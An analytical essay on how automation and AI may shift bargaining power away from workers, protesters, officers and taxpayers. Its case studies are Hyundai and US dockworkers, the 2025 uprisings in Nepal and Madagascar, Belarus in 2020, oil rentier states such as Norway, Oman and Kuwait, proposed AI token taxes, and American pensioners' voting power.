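In the 1950s, the Port of New York had more than 30,000 longshore workers. In 2024, some 45,000 people could stop container traffic on the whole Atlantic and Gulf coasts, which handled far more cargo. Containers had eliminated most of the labor needed to move each ton of freight, but nobody could unload the ships without the remaining workers. Each worker could therefore hold up much more trade than one in the 1950s could.

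The table illustrates this with the Hyundai figures. It assumes a factory with the same output, which loses 38 billion won in sales for each hour it is stopped.

| Stage of automation | Workers | Output a strike stops | Sales lost per hour | Sales lost per hour for each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai in 2026 | 40,000 | All | 38 billion won | About 1 million won |
| Robots do most of the work, but nothing runs without the remaining workers | 4,000 | All | 38 billion won | About 10 million won |
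| Robots can also do most of the remaining work during a strike | 4,000 | 10% | 3.8 billion won | About 1 million won |
| Robots can do everything | 4,000 | None | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through automation, each worker has ten times as much leverage as before. The company can also afford to pay 4,000 people very well to avoid a loss of 38 billion won an hour. The same reasoning may help explain why American dockworkers are among the best-paid manual workers in the country. A union's power depends on how much of the output would continue without its members, so a fall in the number of jobs does not necessarily mean that the union is losing power.

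Only the workers who remain have this leverage. The 36,000 who left the factory cannot stop production, and the remaining workers may not bargain on their behalf. Even the B men of 1960, who were still on the docks, got little. The leverage also won't last if the company can automate the last few tasks. It has a strong reason to do so because each strike is expensive, and a small workforce is easier to buy out.

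Experience on the West Coast suggests the middle stage can last a long time. The ILWU's 2008 contract allowed employers to automate terminals, and several in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so. Yet in 2023, after a year of talks and some disruption at the ports, the union won a 32 percent raise over six years. People still operate and repair much of the equipment. An AI system that could learn the remaining tasks would be far more flexible than the industrial machines of that period, so the next such stage could be much shorter.

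Better analysis could help a union recognize which stage it is in. The best time to seek guarantees is before the company can run without the remaining workers, but members who are winning large raises may see no reason to trade them for protection they do not yet need. Union leaders could use a forecast of which tasks will be automated next to argue for trading earlier. Hyundai's union will have another chance to seek guarantees in its 2027 talks, a year before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

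## Protests organized online: Nepal, Madagascar and Belarus

Hyundai's workers had a union that could call a strike and expect its members to follow, but most citizens have no such organization. Few governments could survive if much of the population stopped working and obeying on the same day. But a person who does so alone only loses a job or goes to jail, so most of citizens' leverage goes unused.

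Phones and social networks make it easier to organize. They helped protesters in Nepal in September 2025 and in Madagascar a few weeks later, and both governments fell. Belarusians had similar tools in 2020, but their president stayed in power.

| | Nepal, 2025 | Madagascar, 2025 | Belarus, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Discord | Facebook, Discord, BitChat | Telegram |
| Who stopped cooperating | Police, several ministers | Some unions and state employees, then soldiers | Some factory workers, state TV staff, individual officers |
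| What the armed forces did | The army held back until the prime minister had resigned | One army unit mutinied and the gendarmerie followed | They stayed loyal |
| Result | Prime minister resigned on the second day | President fled in under three weeks | President stayed |

Protesters in Nepal, Madagascar and Belarus organized through ordinary chat and messaging services. AI could make such organizing even easier, for example by translating appeals or summarizing thousands of messages, so the three cases give some idea of what better coordination can and cannot achieve.

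### Do these tools bring people onto the streets?

The strongest evidence that social networks increase protest comes from Russia, where protests broke out in December 2011 after fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) examined whether VK, the country's largest social network, had made a difference. They studied 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote. Simply comparing cities with many and few VK users would not answer the question, because the two groups probably differ in other ways that affect protest.

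The researchers used an accident in VK's history. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006 among his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, and their friends and relatives at home joined early. VK therefore got a head start in cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years, but not in cities that sent more a few years earlier or later.

Using this difference, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before the network existed, which makes it less likely that cities with more VK users were simply more rebellious.

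VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to act together, rather than turning people against the government. The ruling party won slightly more votes in cities with more VK users, and residents of those cities were less likely to say, weeks before the election, that they were ready to protest. VK's effect on protests was stronger in large cities, where logistics are harder. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both.

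Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's later summary, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), reports that the results held after mistakes in two control variables were corrected. It also notes that the protests had surprised the Russian government, and warns that a government with time to prepare could censor or manipulate the network. Durov left VK in 2014, saying that he had refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protest groups.

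In *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei describe a more conditional effect in Africa. They compared small areas within countries between 1998 and 2012, as basic mobile phone coverage spread. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage grew more slowly in areas with frequent storms. They used this difference to separate the effect of phones from that of wealth or city life.

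Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, depending on the method of counting protests. Better coordination and better information each accounted for about half of the effect.

Both studies measured protests rather than what the protesters won. The Russian protesters got a few concessions, including the return of elections for regional governors, but Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months later and parliament sharply raised the fines for unauthorized protests.

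### Nepal

On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government banned 26 social media and messaging platforms that had not registered with it. A deliberately leaderless movement of young people, already angry about corruption, organized a protest in a few days, largely on Discord, a chat service. The ban covered Discord too, but users got around it with virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from. According to Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025), groups opposing the ban soon had tens of thousands of members.

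Officials expected about 8,000 people, according to *Five days, five questions* (Dahal and Neupane, 2026). The crowd on September 8 was much larger and overran the only barricade on the way to parliament. Police fired on the protesters for hours, killing 17 people in Kathmandu and two elsewhere. That evening the home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban.

The killings brought out more people the next day, including some who apparently had no connection to the original protest. Crowds burned the parliament and the Supreme Court, beat politicians and overran most of the capital's police stations. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned that afternoon. At least 76 people died over the two days. Events moved too fast for strikes or unpaid taxes to matter. Oli fell because crowds were attacking the state and the people who normally protect it had stopped.

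Accounts of the army's part in this differ. Army chief Ashok Raj Sigdel and the other security heads agreed that morning not to use force and to ask Oli to resign, according to *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister* (Pokharel, 2025). Sigdel later told an official inquiry that he had given Oli a choice between seeking a political solution, resigning if necessary, and having his cabinet formally recommend deploying the army, which was ready to take control (Republica's *Army Chief proposed two options to PM Oli during Gen-Z protests*). On this account, the army received no order that it could have refused.

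The inquiry was much more critical. Nepal News' *Here's what the Karki Commission said* (2026) reports that local officials across the country asked for soldiers who never came, and that guards at the prime minister's residence left their posts as the crowd arrived. The army's legal explanation is also hard to reconcile with what it did next. Dahal and Neupane found that troops took control of the streets at about 10 p.m., after Oli had gone, although the government said it had never decided to mobilize them. Whatever the reason for the delay, Oli could not rely on the army while he still held office.

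Discord then helped a leaderless movement agree on a candidate for prime minister. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal* describes hours of debate on a server that had more than 145,000 members and separate channels for checking facts. In the final poll, former chief justice Sushila Karki won 3,833 of 7,713 votes, so at most about 5 percent of the members voted. A lawyer had already proposed her name at army headquarters, according to Dahal and Neupane, and Sigdel passed the movement's recommendation to the president.

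The online vote gave the young negotiators a clear position and some claim to speak for others. But the president and the army had reason to listen because the old government had collapsed and the crowds might return. In this case the political change lasted. Balendra Shah, the Kathmandu mayor who had backed Karki, was prime minister by late March 2026, when police arrested Oli in an investigation into the protesters' deaths (JURIST's *Nepal arrests former prime minister and others*).

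### Madagascar

The protests in Madagascar began on September 25, 2025, over power and water cuts. A Facebook page called "Gen Z Madagascar" already had more than 100,000 followers. Activists coordinated on Discord, where they asked Nepalis for tactical advice. They told people to install BitChat, which passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, in case the government shut down the internet. These details come from *Gen Z, Digital Activism, and Regime Change in Madagascar* (Shi, 2025). The police were used to arresting protest leaders, but this protest had few.

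Yet coordination alone did not bring down President Andry Rajoelina. Paingotra (2026) writes in *Un an de Refondation* that brutal repression had stalled the movement, mainly at the hands of the gendarmerie, a paramilitary police force. DW reported that the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths, a number Rajoelina disputed.

Some state employees had begun to withdraw their cooperation. According to marxist.co.za (2025), a partisan source, junior doctors, civil servants and workers at the water and electricity company joined calls for a strike, and prison wardens announced they would take no more arrested protesters. If the wardens had kept this up, the police would soon have had nowhere to put the people they arrested.

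The decisive change came on October 11, when an army unit called CAPSAT told the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, left its barracks and escorted protesters to the capital's symbolic central square. The gendarmerie renounced the use of force the next day, and Rajoelina fled. CAPSAT, which is not a combat unit, gets its power from managing the army's personnel, logistics and technical services, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). It had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

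Shi argues that the mutiny cannot fully explain such a quick collapse, since in 2009 Rajoelina had to lead protests for three months before the military backed him. In 2025, activists identified masked gendarmes accused of shooting at protesters and published their names within hours. Shi thinks this divided the security forces and deterred further violence, which is plausible. It is the clearest case in the three uprisings of digital analysis putting pressure on the people who carry out orders. But no one has measured the effect, and CAPSAT's officers had their own reasons to turn against the president. Their commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had reportedly taken part in an earlier plot, according to Good Authority's *Madagascar zipped from mass protests to a military coup* (2025).

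Randrianirina became president and promised elections within two years. A year later, young activists said the government had not met their basic demands (allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests, Little Has Changed* (2026)), and the movement had split into factions (allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026)). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Cloaked in a Cause* argues that the military used the uprising to make its rule look legitimate.

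The protesters had needed the soldiers' help to win. Once the soldiers held power, they needed the protesters much less, and the protesters had no other army unit to turn to.

### Belarus

Belarusians were at least as well organized online. Before the presidential election of August 9, 2020, more than a million people, in a country of about 9.4 million, registered with Golos, a platform built to check the vote count. Around half a million sent photographs of their ballots. At some polling stations, the photographs showed more votes for the opposition candidate, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, than the official result gave her. Election officials still declared that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won about 80 percent of the vote.

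Golos was an impressive gain in capability and convinced many Belarusians that the election result was false. But the courts and the election commission answered to Lukashenko, so the evidence could have an effect only if people acted on it themselves.

The Belarusian government cut off most internet access for three days, but many people could still reach Telegram, the messaging service Durov founded after VK. A small team in Warsaw ran a Telegram channel called Nexta, which gained about two million subscribers and published times and places for protests. On August 16 at least 100,000 people marched in Minsk, and some estimates are twice as high.

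Workers at several large state companies, including Minsk Tractor Works and the potash producer Belaruskali, began to strike. Workers at one factory shouted at Lukashenko to leave. A long strike could have hurt the government badly, because these companies brought in much of the country's export revenue. But most stoppages were short or partial. Managers threatened to dismiss strikers, police arrested their leaders, and many workers had fixed-term contracts that the state could decline to renew. When Tsikhanouskaya called a general strike for October 26, most big plants kept running.

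The security forces also held together. Some police officers resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. In September, hackers leaked the personal details of more than 1,000 officers, much as activists later exposed gendarmes in Madagascar. The arrests continued, and by the end of the year police had detained around 30,000 people.

Russian support meant that each refusal hurt Lukashenko less. When journalists and technicians walked out of Belarusian state television, he brought in Russians to replace them. In late August, Putin said he had formed a police reserve to send to Belarus if necessary, and in September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. In bargaining terms, Lukashenko had an outside option. A Belarusian officer thinking of refusing an order had to consider that a Russian might carry it out instead, leaving Lukashenko in power to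 punish him.

The clearest difference between Belarus and the other two countries is that Lukashenko kept the protection of his armed forces, while Oli and Rajoelina lost theirs, although three cases cannot rule out other explanations for the different outcome. Protest size does not explain it. A march of 100,000 people in Belarus was more than 1 percent of the population, but would have been about a third of 1 percent of Nepal's roughly 30 million people.

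### More campaigns and a lower success rate

The protests in Belarus fit a wider rise in nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Slightly more than half were mainly nonviolent. At least 96 nonviolent campaigns began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade, itself a record.

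Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often as they have become more common. Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. About 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent have since 2010, compared with 8 percent of armed campaigns. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the success rate of protest movements had fallen to about one in six in Chenoweth's newer data, although that figure covered only a couple of unusual pandemic years.

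Governments may have learned to divide movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth finds the more convincing explanations in the movements themselves:

- **Size.** The average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010.
- **Tactics.** Recent movements rely heavily on demonstrations and neglect strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation, which can cost a government more.
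- **Digital organizing.** Social media can gather a crowd quickly, but the resulting movements are worse at planning, negotiating and keeping up the pressure. The same tools help governments find dissidents.
- **Violence.** More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Violence gives the authorities an excuse for a crackdown and keeps other people away.

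These patterns in historical data do not prove that digital organizing caused the decline. Nepal's uprising had nearly all of the supposed weaknesses, yet it won in two days.

Easier organizing could also lower the success rate without weakening any particular movement. If a protest used to take months to prepare, only groups with strong support would have managed to hold one, whereas weaker groups now can too. Chenoweth's figures are consistent with this explanation. If 40 percent of the 60 new campaigns in the 2000s succeeded, the lowest rate consistent with the article, that would be 24 successes, while 34 percent of the 96 campaigns that followed would be about 33. The number of governments that fell to such campaigns may therefore not have declined.

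In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains why a government might respond less to a crowd that gathered easily. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food, sound equipment and volunteer marshals for about 250,000 people. Politicians who saw it knew the organizations behind it could also run boycotts and register voters. A march organized through two weeks of online posts may draw just as many angry people, but it gives much less evidence of what they can do next.

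Tufekci adds that people also learn to make decisions together through the tedious work of preparing a march. Movements that skip this work can get stuck when they need to change tactics or negotiate. During the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park, the government offered talks, but the protesters had no accepted way to choose who should speak for them. Nepal's Discord vote partly addressed this problem, and AI tools that summarize opinions and find points of agreement might improve on it. Perhaps AI representatives could negotiate a common position for their users.

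Tools that make protests easier to organize cannot solve the problem of the weaker signal, and they probably make it worse. If anyone can fill a square with an afternoon's work, a government learns very little from seeing it full. It may also underestimate the crowd, as Nepal's officials did when they expected a small protest.

Unlike a protest, a strike does not depend on what the government infers from it. A stopped potash mine loses the same revenue whether its workers took a year or an hour to organize. Chenoweth cites Hong Kong's hospital workers, who went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the border with mainland China be closed against the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. Coordination tools are therefore most valuable to people who have something to withhold.

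### The people who carry out orders

Police and soldiers have unusual power when they refuse to cooperate. A ruler can survive a strike or a tax revolt for a while by arresting its leaders and frightening everyone else, but needs police and soldiers to make the arrests. Chenoweth argues that large nonviolent movements win mainly by causing these forces to defect. The movements draw in people from every part of society, so officers are more likely to find relatives and neighbors in the crowd. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević fell from power.

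Each officer's decision depends on what the others do. An officer who refuses orders alone may face a court-martial, while one who refuses along with most of the force may become a hero. This is the same coordination problem the protesters face, and CAPSAT's video appeal helped solve it by showing every other unit that a mutiny had already begun.

Automation would raise the number of officers who must refuse orders before a ruler loses control. Suppose he has 10,000 officers and needs 6,000 of them to control the capital. He loses control if more than 4,000 refuse. If cameras, drones and software reduce the number he needs to 1,000, he keeps control even if 9,000 refuse. He can also choose the 1,000 for their loyalty and pay them extremely well. A tool that doubled the number of officers willing to refuse, from 2,500 to 5,000, would make him lose control in the first case but not in the second.

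The remaining officers might gain leverage, as the remaining dockworkers did. CAPSAT's mutiny suggests that technicians and administrators can matter more than the troops in the street, and an automated force would need people to repair and supply it. But a ruler can watch a few hundred technicians much more closely than an entire army.

By 2026, surveillance was more automated than weapons were. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million and used well over 100,000 informants. Software can now do part of that work. According to Steven Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019. In 2023 Reuters reported that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of Russian protesters, some of whom the police detained on the Moscow metro before they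 could reach a demonstration. In December 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on the Belarusian company Synesis for supplying the authorities with a video platform that could recognize faces, though the company contested the sanctions.

This kind of surveillance already weakens coordination, because police can use posts about where to meet to learn who is likely to come. But it still requires police, since an officer has to arrest the protester a camera can identify on the metro.

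Weapons that could replace the officer were much less developed. Some drones in the war in Ukraine can follow a target on their own for the last part of a flight, but they still need many people to launch, repair and supply them. Controlling a city also differs from destroying a vehicle because it requires guarding buildings, searching homes and holding prisoners. In 2025, the governments of Nepal and Madagascar relied on people for these tasks, and they fell when enough of those people stopped doing them.

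## Oil states and taxation: do governments listen less when they do not need citizens' money?

A ruler has to pay the police and soldiers who keep him in power. In most countries the money comes from taxes on what people earn and spend, so citizens have something the government needs. A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers without taxing citizens. Political scientists call a country that lives largely on such income a rentier state, from the economic term "rent", meaning income from owning something scarce. Several countries haven't needed much tax from their citizens for decades, so their history is a partial test of whether governments listen less to people whose money they don't need.

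In Charles Tilly's account of European history, which Kulveit and colleagues use, wars came to cost more than kings earned from royal lands and the sale of offices, so kings needed new taxes. Subjects who resisted those taxes could often get something in return, such as more power for parliament. Oil revenue reverses this process by letting a ruler keep taxes low. People who pay little tax have less reason to watch how he spends the money, and those who complain anyway have no payment to withhold. He can also spend some of the oil money on jobs and favors for his supporters.

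Governments that receive resource revenue do not always lower taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts after a 1999 reform gave some of them revenue from natural resources. The districts that received the money spent more but did not lower local taxes. However, Indonesian districts have limited control over taxes, so this is a weak test of what a national ruler would do.

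### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect a government that gets its revenue from AI to invest less in its people. A government recovers what it spends on a school when the pupils grow up and pay taxes, but it loses that return if AI companies pay the taxes instead. They suggest watching where state revenue comes from as a warning sign. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

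They expect AI to weaken people's position more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, while AI and robots might do those jobs too. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries, but a government funded by AI would not have to plan for its income running out.

Most oil states control their oil, but private companies own the leading American AI systems. A government that lived on AI revenue might therefore still have taxpayers to bargain with, but they would be a few very large companies that could threaten to move abroad. The government might listen closely to them and ignore everyone else.

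Oil wealth does not always leave a population poor. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for public services when they fear an uprising. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in Dhofar province.

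If they are right, Omanis had leverage that did not depend on taxes. It won them clinics and schools but no power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They also warn that a ruler who has bought off his people can go back to repression. In Oman, though, the concession long outlasted the immediate danger. Child mortality kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s.

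### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those with more oil were less democratic, even after accounting for income and religion. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he reviewed later research and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

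Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in much more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. Comparing a country with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its location. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to reduce democracy. They also graphed the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only 8 of them and to rise in 19.

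Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. One of their objections is that a country's own past does not show how it would have developed without oil. Suppose an oil state's score on a 100-point democracy scale rises from 20 to 30, while similar countries without oil go from 20 to 50. The oil state has improved on its own past but is now 20 points behind the others. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when both groups became more democratic but the countries without oil moved further and faster.

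Andersen and Ross's other objection is that the data, which run from 1800 to 2006, consist mostly of years in which oil could not have freed many governments from depending on taxpayers. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments took over the companies' local operations or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

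The simple counts fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point assuming the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points assuming it began in 1984.

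Andersen and Ross have the stronger case for the period since 1980, because they compare oil states with countries without oil and account for lasting differences between countries. But they acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. Six of the eleven countries they count as steady producers since 1960 are on the Persian Gulf, where the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the wars that followed may have held back democracy too.

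If AI follows the same pattern, accountability would be at risk once governments collect most of their revenue from AI, which may be years after AI companies become rich. But none of these studies isolates the effect of taxation. Oil money also buys weapons and supporters, and an autocrat with plenty of both may stay in power even if he taxes heavily.

### What taxpayers do

Experiments can separate the effect of a tax from the effects of what oil money buys. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java that was expecting oil revenue. All of them earned money for taking part. A randomly chosen tax group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and had to hand back 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district. The others received 10,000 and paid nothing, so both groups kept the same amount. Canvassers also described the district's budget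 differently, emphasizing taxes to the tax group and oil revenue and central government grants to the others.

About 81 percent of the tax group wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 percent of the windfall group. Among people who had received no information about spending, the tax group was about 6 percentage points more likely, on balance, to use a postcard campaign to demand better government. These effects are small, but the tax was also very small. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a later check using Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims.

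Half of each group also learned how the district really spent its budget. People had guessed that about 55 percent went to services and programs for citizens, but the true share was about 30 percent. Learning this raised interest in the budget by 7 or 8 percentage points in both groups, and the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as the tax group did. This is encouraging for AI tools, because a program that explained an oil district's budget to its residents might produce much of the vigilance that taxes would, although it would not give residents a payment to withhold.

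Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a 2016 property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door to register homes and ask for the tax, in neighborhoods chosen at random from the city's 356. In the neighborhoods they visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely to attend a town hall meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in time and transport.

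Many residents seem to have treated the tax as a bargaining chip. In the taxed neighborhoods, 86 percent of participants had not paid, and about a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying taxes to better government. One person complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Some people who had already paid also took part, so bargaining doesn't fully explain the participation. Residents of taxed neighborhoods also came to see the government as more capable, which may have made complaining seem more worthwhile.

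The residents' threat was fairly weak, since the property tax made up just under 5 percent of the province's revenue. Many of them had also never faced such a demand before, and ICTD, a research center on taxation and development, notes that the effect might wear off as people get used to it.

People in Kananga could refuse to pay tax because the state was too weak to force them. In richer countries, employers usually deduct income tax before workers receive their wages, so few workers could refuse. Their leverage is less direct and comes from the government's need for them to keep working and earning, a need that automation could remove.

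Both experiments measured what citizens did, and neither shows that the government made concessions. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, studied how governments spent the money. A program in Brazil helped municipalities collect more of their own taxes, and they joined it at different times. They used the additional taxes to improve the quantity and quality of school infrastructure, while additional grants, which they were just as free to spend, had no effect on it. This fits the rentier argument well, but it does not show that pressure from taxpayers was the reason. Mayors who chose to improve tax collection may have already planned to spend the money on schools.

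Taxpayers also have to know they are paying. Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They found it easier to give people a sense of ownership over taxes than over the mining money, but people who were barely aware of paying taxes were less likely to feel the revenue was theirs.

### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still among the world's richest and most democratic countries. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine credit excellent governance alone. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, on the country having been a stable democracy since 1905. It also had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before anyone found oil.

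A single country cannot prove that institutions made the difference. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the online forum LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways. But broader research also suggests that institutions matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

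Norway's government serves its people despite its oil wealth, but Norwegians have never lost their leverage over it. If oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue, the other 70 percent must come from elsewhere, including in large part from taxes on Norwegians' wages and spending. About half of Norwegian employees belong to unions, and the oil industry cannot run without workers. Norway therefore shows that a large windfall need not corrupt a democracy that still depends on its citizens, but it is not evidence of what happens when that dependence ends.

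Norway is better evidence that people can use their leverage, while they still have it, to secure future income. Parliament created the oil fund in 1990. Since 2001, a budget rule has limited what governments spend from the fund, on average over time, to its expected annual return, currently about 3 percent. This keeps most of the money away from any one government, but the rule is a political agreement, and a majority in parliament could change it. It has lasted because parties and voters have kept supporting it. If Norwegians' work and taxes stopped mattering, only their votes would protect the fund.

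Good institutions may not last either. Princeton University describes a model in which a shock, such as a fall in commodity prices, can make even a diversified region dependent on its resources, and the region may stay dependent after conditions improve. This result is theoretical, but Kuwait is a real example of how fragile an elected body can be when oil revenue funds the government.

Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax. They have elected a parliament since the 1960s, and its members have won generous benefits for citizens and forced ministers out of office. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs did much the same in 1976 and 1986. Kuwait was never as democratic as Norway, so weak institutions may explain the dissolutions just as well as oil does, but the emir did not have to worry that taxpayers would stop paying.

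### Taxing AI early

People could also try to secure income from AI while they still have leverage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. A government might add 10 percent to the price of tokens. It would collect the tax where the customer uses the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens an AI company had sold.

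Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose all incentive to do so. They cite the experience of oil states as evidence, but they include Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its record on child mortality.

This reasoning confuses the incentive to tax AI with the incentive to spend the money on citizens. A government that was losing its income tax would want to tax AI more than ever, because the government itself would need the money. But it might lose the incentive to spend that money on its citizens, and a tax would not restore it. A token tax could even bring the rentier state closer by moving the government's revenue from wages to AI. To protect citizens, the law would also have to settle who gets the money, for example by paying it out in equal shares or putting it in a fund like Norway's.

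There are better reasons to start early. AI companies and the countries where they are based may become powerful enough to block a tax. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and they suggest that groups of countries act together. A tax that already exists also has officials who know how to collect it, and perhaps beneficiaries who would fight its repeal.

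Yet Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in the tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels, in response to the objection that it would discourage innovation. A government could reconcile the two ideas in principle by passing the law now and collecting the tax later. But a later government could repeal the law just before it took effect, when the companies would have the most to gain from repeal and citizens might have little power left to prevent it. A small tax that starts now would be safer.

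The tax may also miss the use of AI that matters most. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, so a company that replaced a clerk with AI would apparently owe nothing. Even without this exemption, the tax might bring in very little. If the government collected $15,000 in taxes on the clerk's $50,000 salary, and the AI that does the same work costs $5,000, a 10 percent token tax would raise $500. A 21 percent tax on profits would raise $9,450 from the $45,000 the company saves, provided it did not move the profit abroad.

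Consumers would probably pay part of a token tax through higher prices, which would make them taxpayers of a sort. But they could easily overlook a tax included in a subscription price, and the Peruvian experiment suggests that people who do not notice a tax feel little ownership of the revenue. Listing the tax separately on the bill might help, as might an AI tool that showed them where the money went. If people lived mainly on state payments, though, the state would be taxing money it had just given them and would lose little if they stopped buying AI.

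## Voters who do not work: American pensioners and the disenfranchised South

Few groups defend their benefits as well as American pensioners, largely because pensioners vote. About three quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those under 25. Most pensioners have no job to walk out of, and much of their income comes from the government, so politicians could safely ignore them if influence rested only on labor and taxes.

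Black farm workers in the American South lost the vote around 1900, even though planters could not grow cotton or sugar without them. Doing essential work therefore does not guarantee that people keep their political influence, and people can also have influence without working, as American pensioners do.

### How pensioners became powerful

Harvard Magazine's *Making Things Happen* (2003) describes the elderly as historically among the poorest and most politically excluded Americans. Congress created Social Security, the national pension program, in 1935, but the first pensions were small and reached only a fraction of retirees. By the 1970s the program covered nearly all older Americans and kept most of them out of poverty. By the early 1980s the elderly had overtaken younger people in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials.

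*How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), by the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell, argues that Social Security itself helped cause this change. Her *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* gives three reasons. A steady income and better health left older people more able to take part in politics. Their pensions gave them an obvious stake in what the government did. And sharing a program turned a scattered age group into one that parties and organizations such as AARP, the largest lobby for older Americans, could mobilize.

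Much else changed between 1935 and 1980, so the rise in participation is weak evidence by itself. A comparison among pensioners is more convincing. Richer Americans usually participate more in politics than poorer ones, but Campbell found the reverse for Social Security in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002). Poorer pensioners, who depended more on the program, were more likely to write letters about it and to vote and donate with it in mind.

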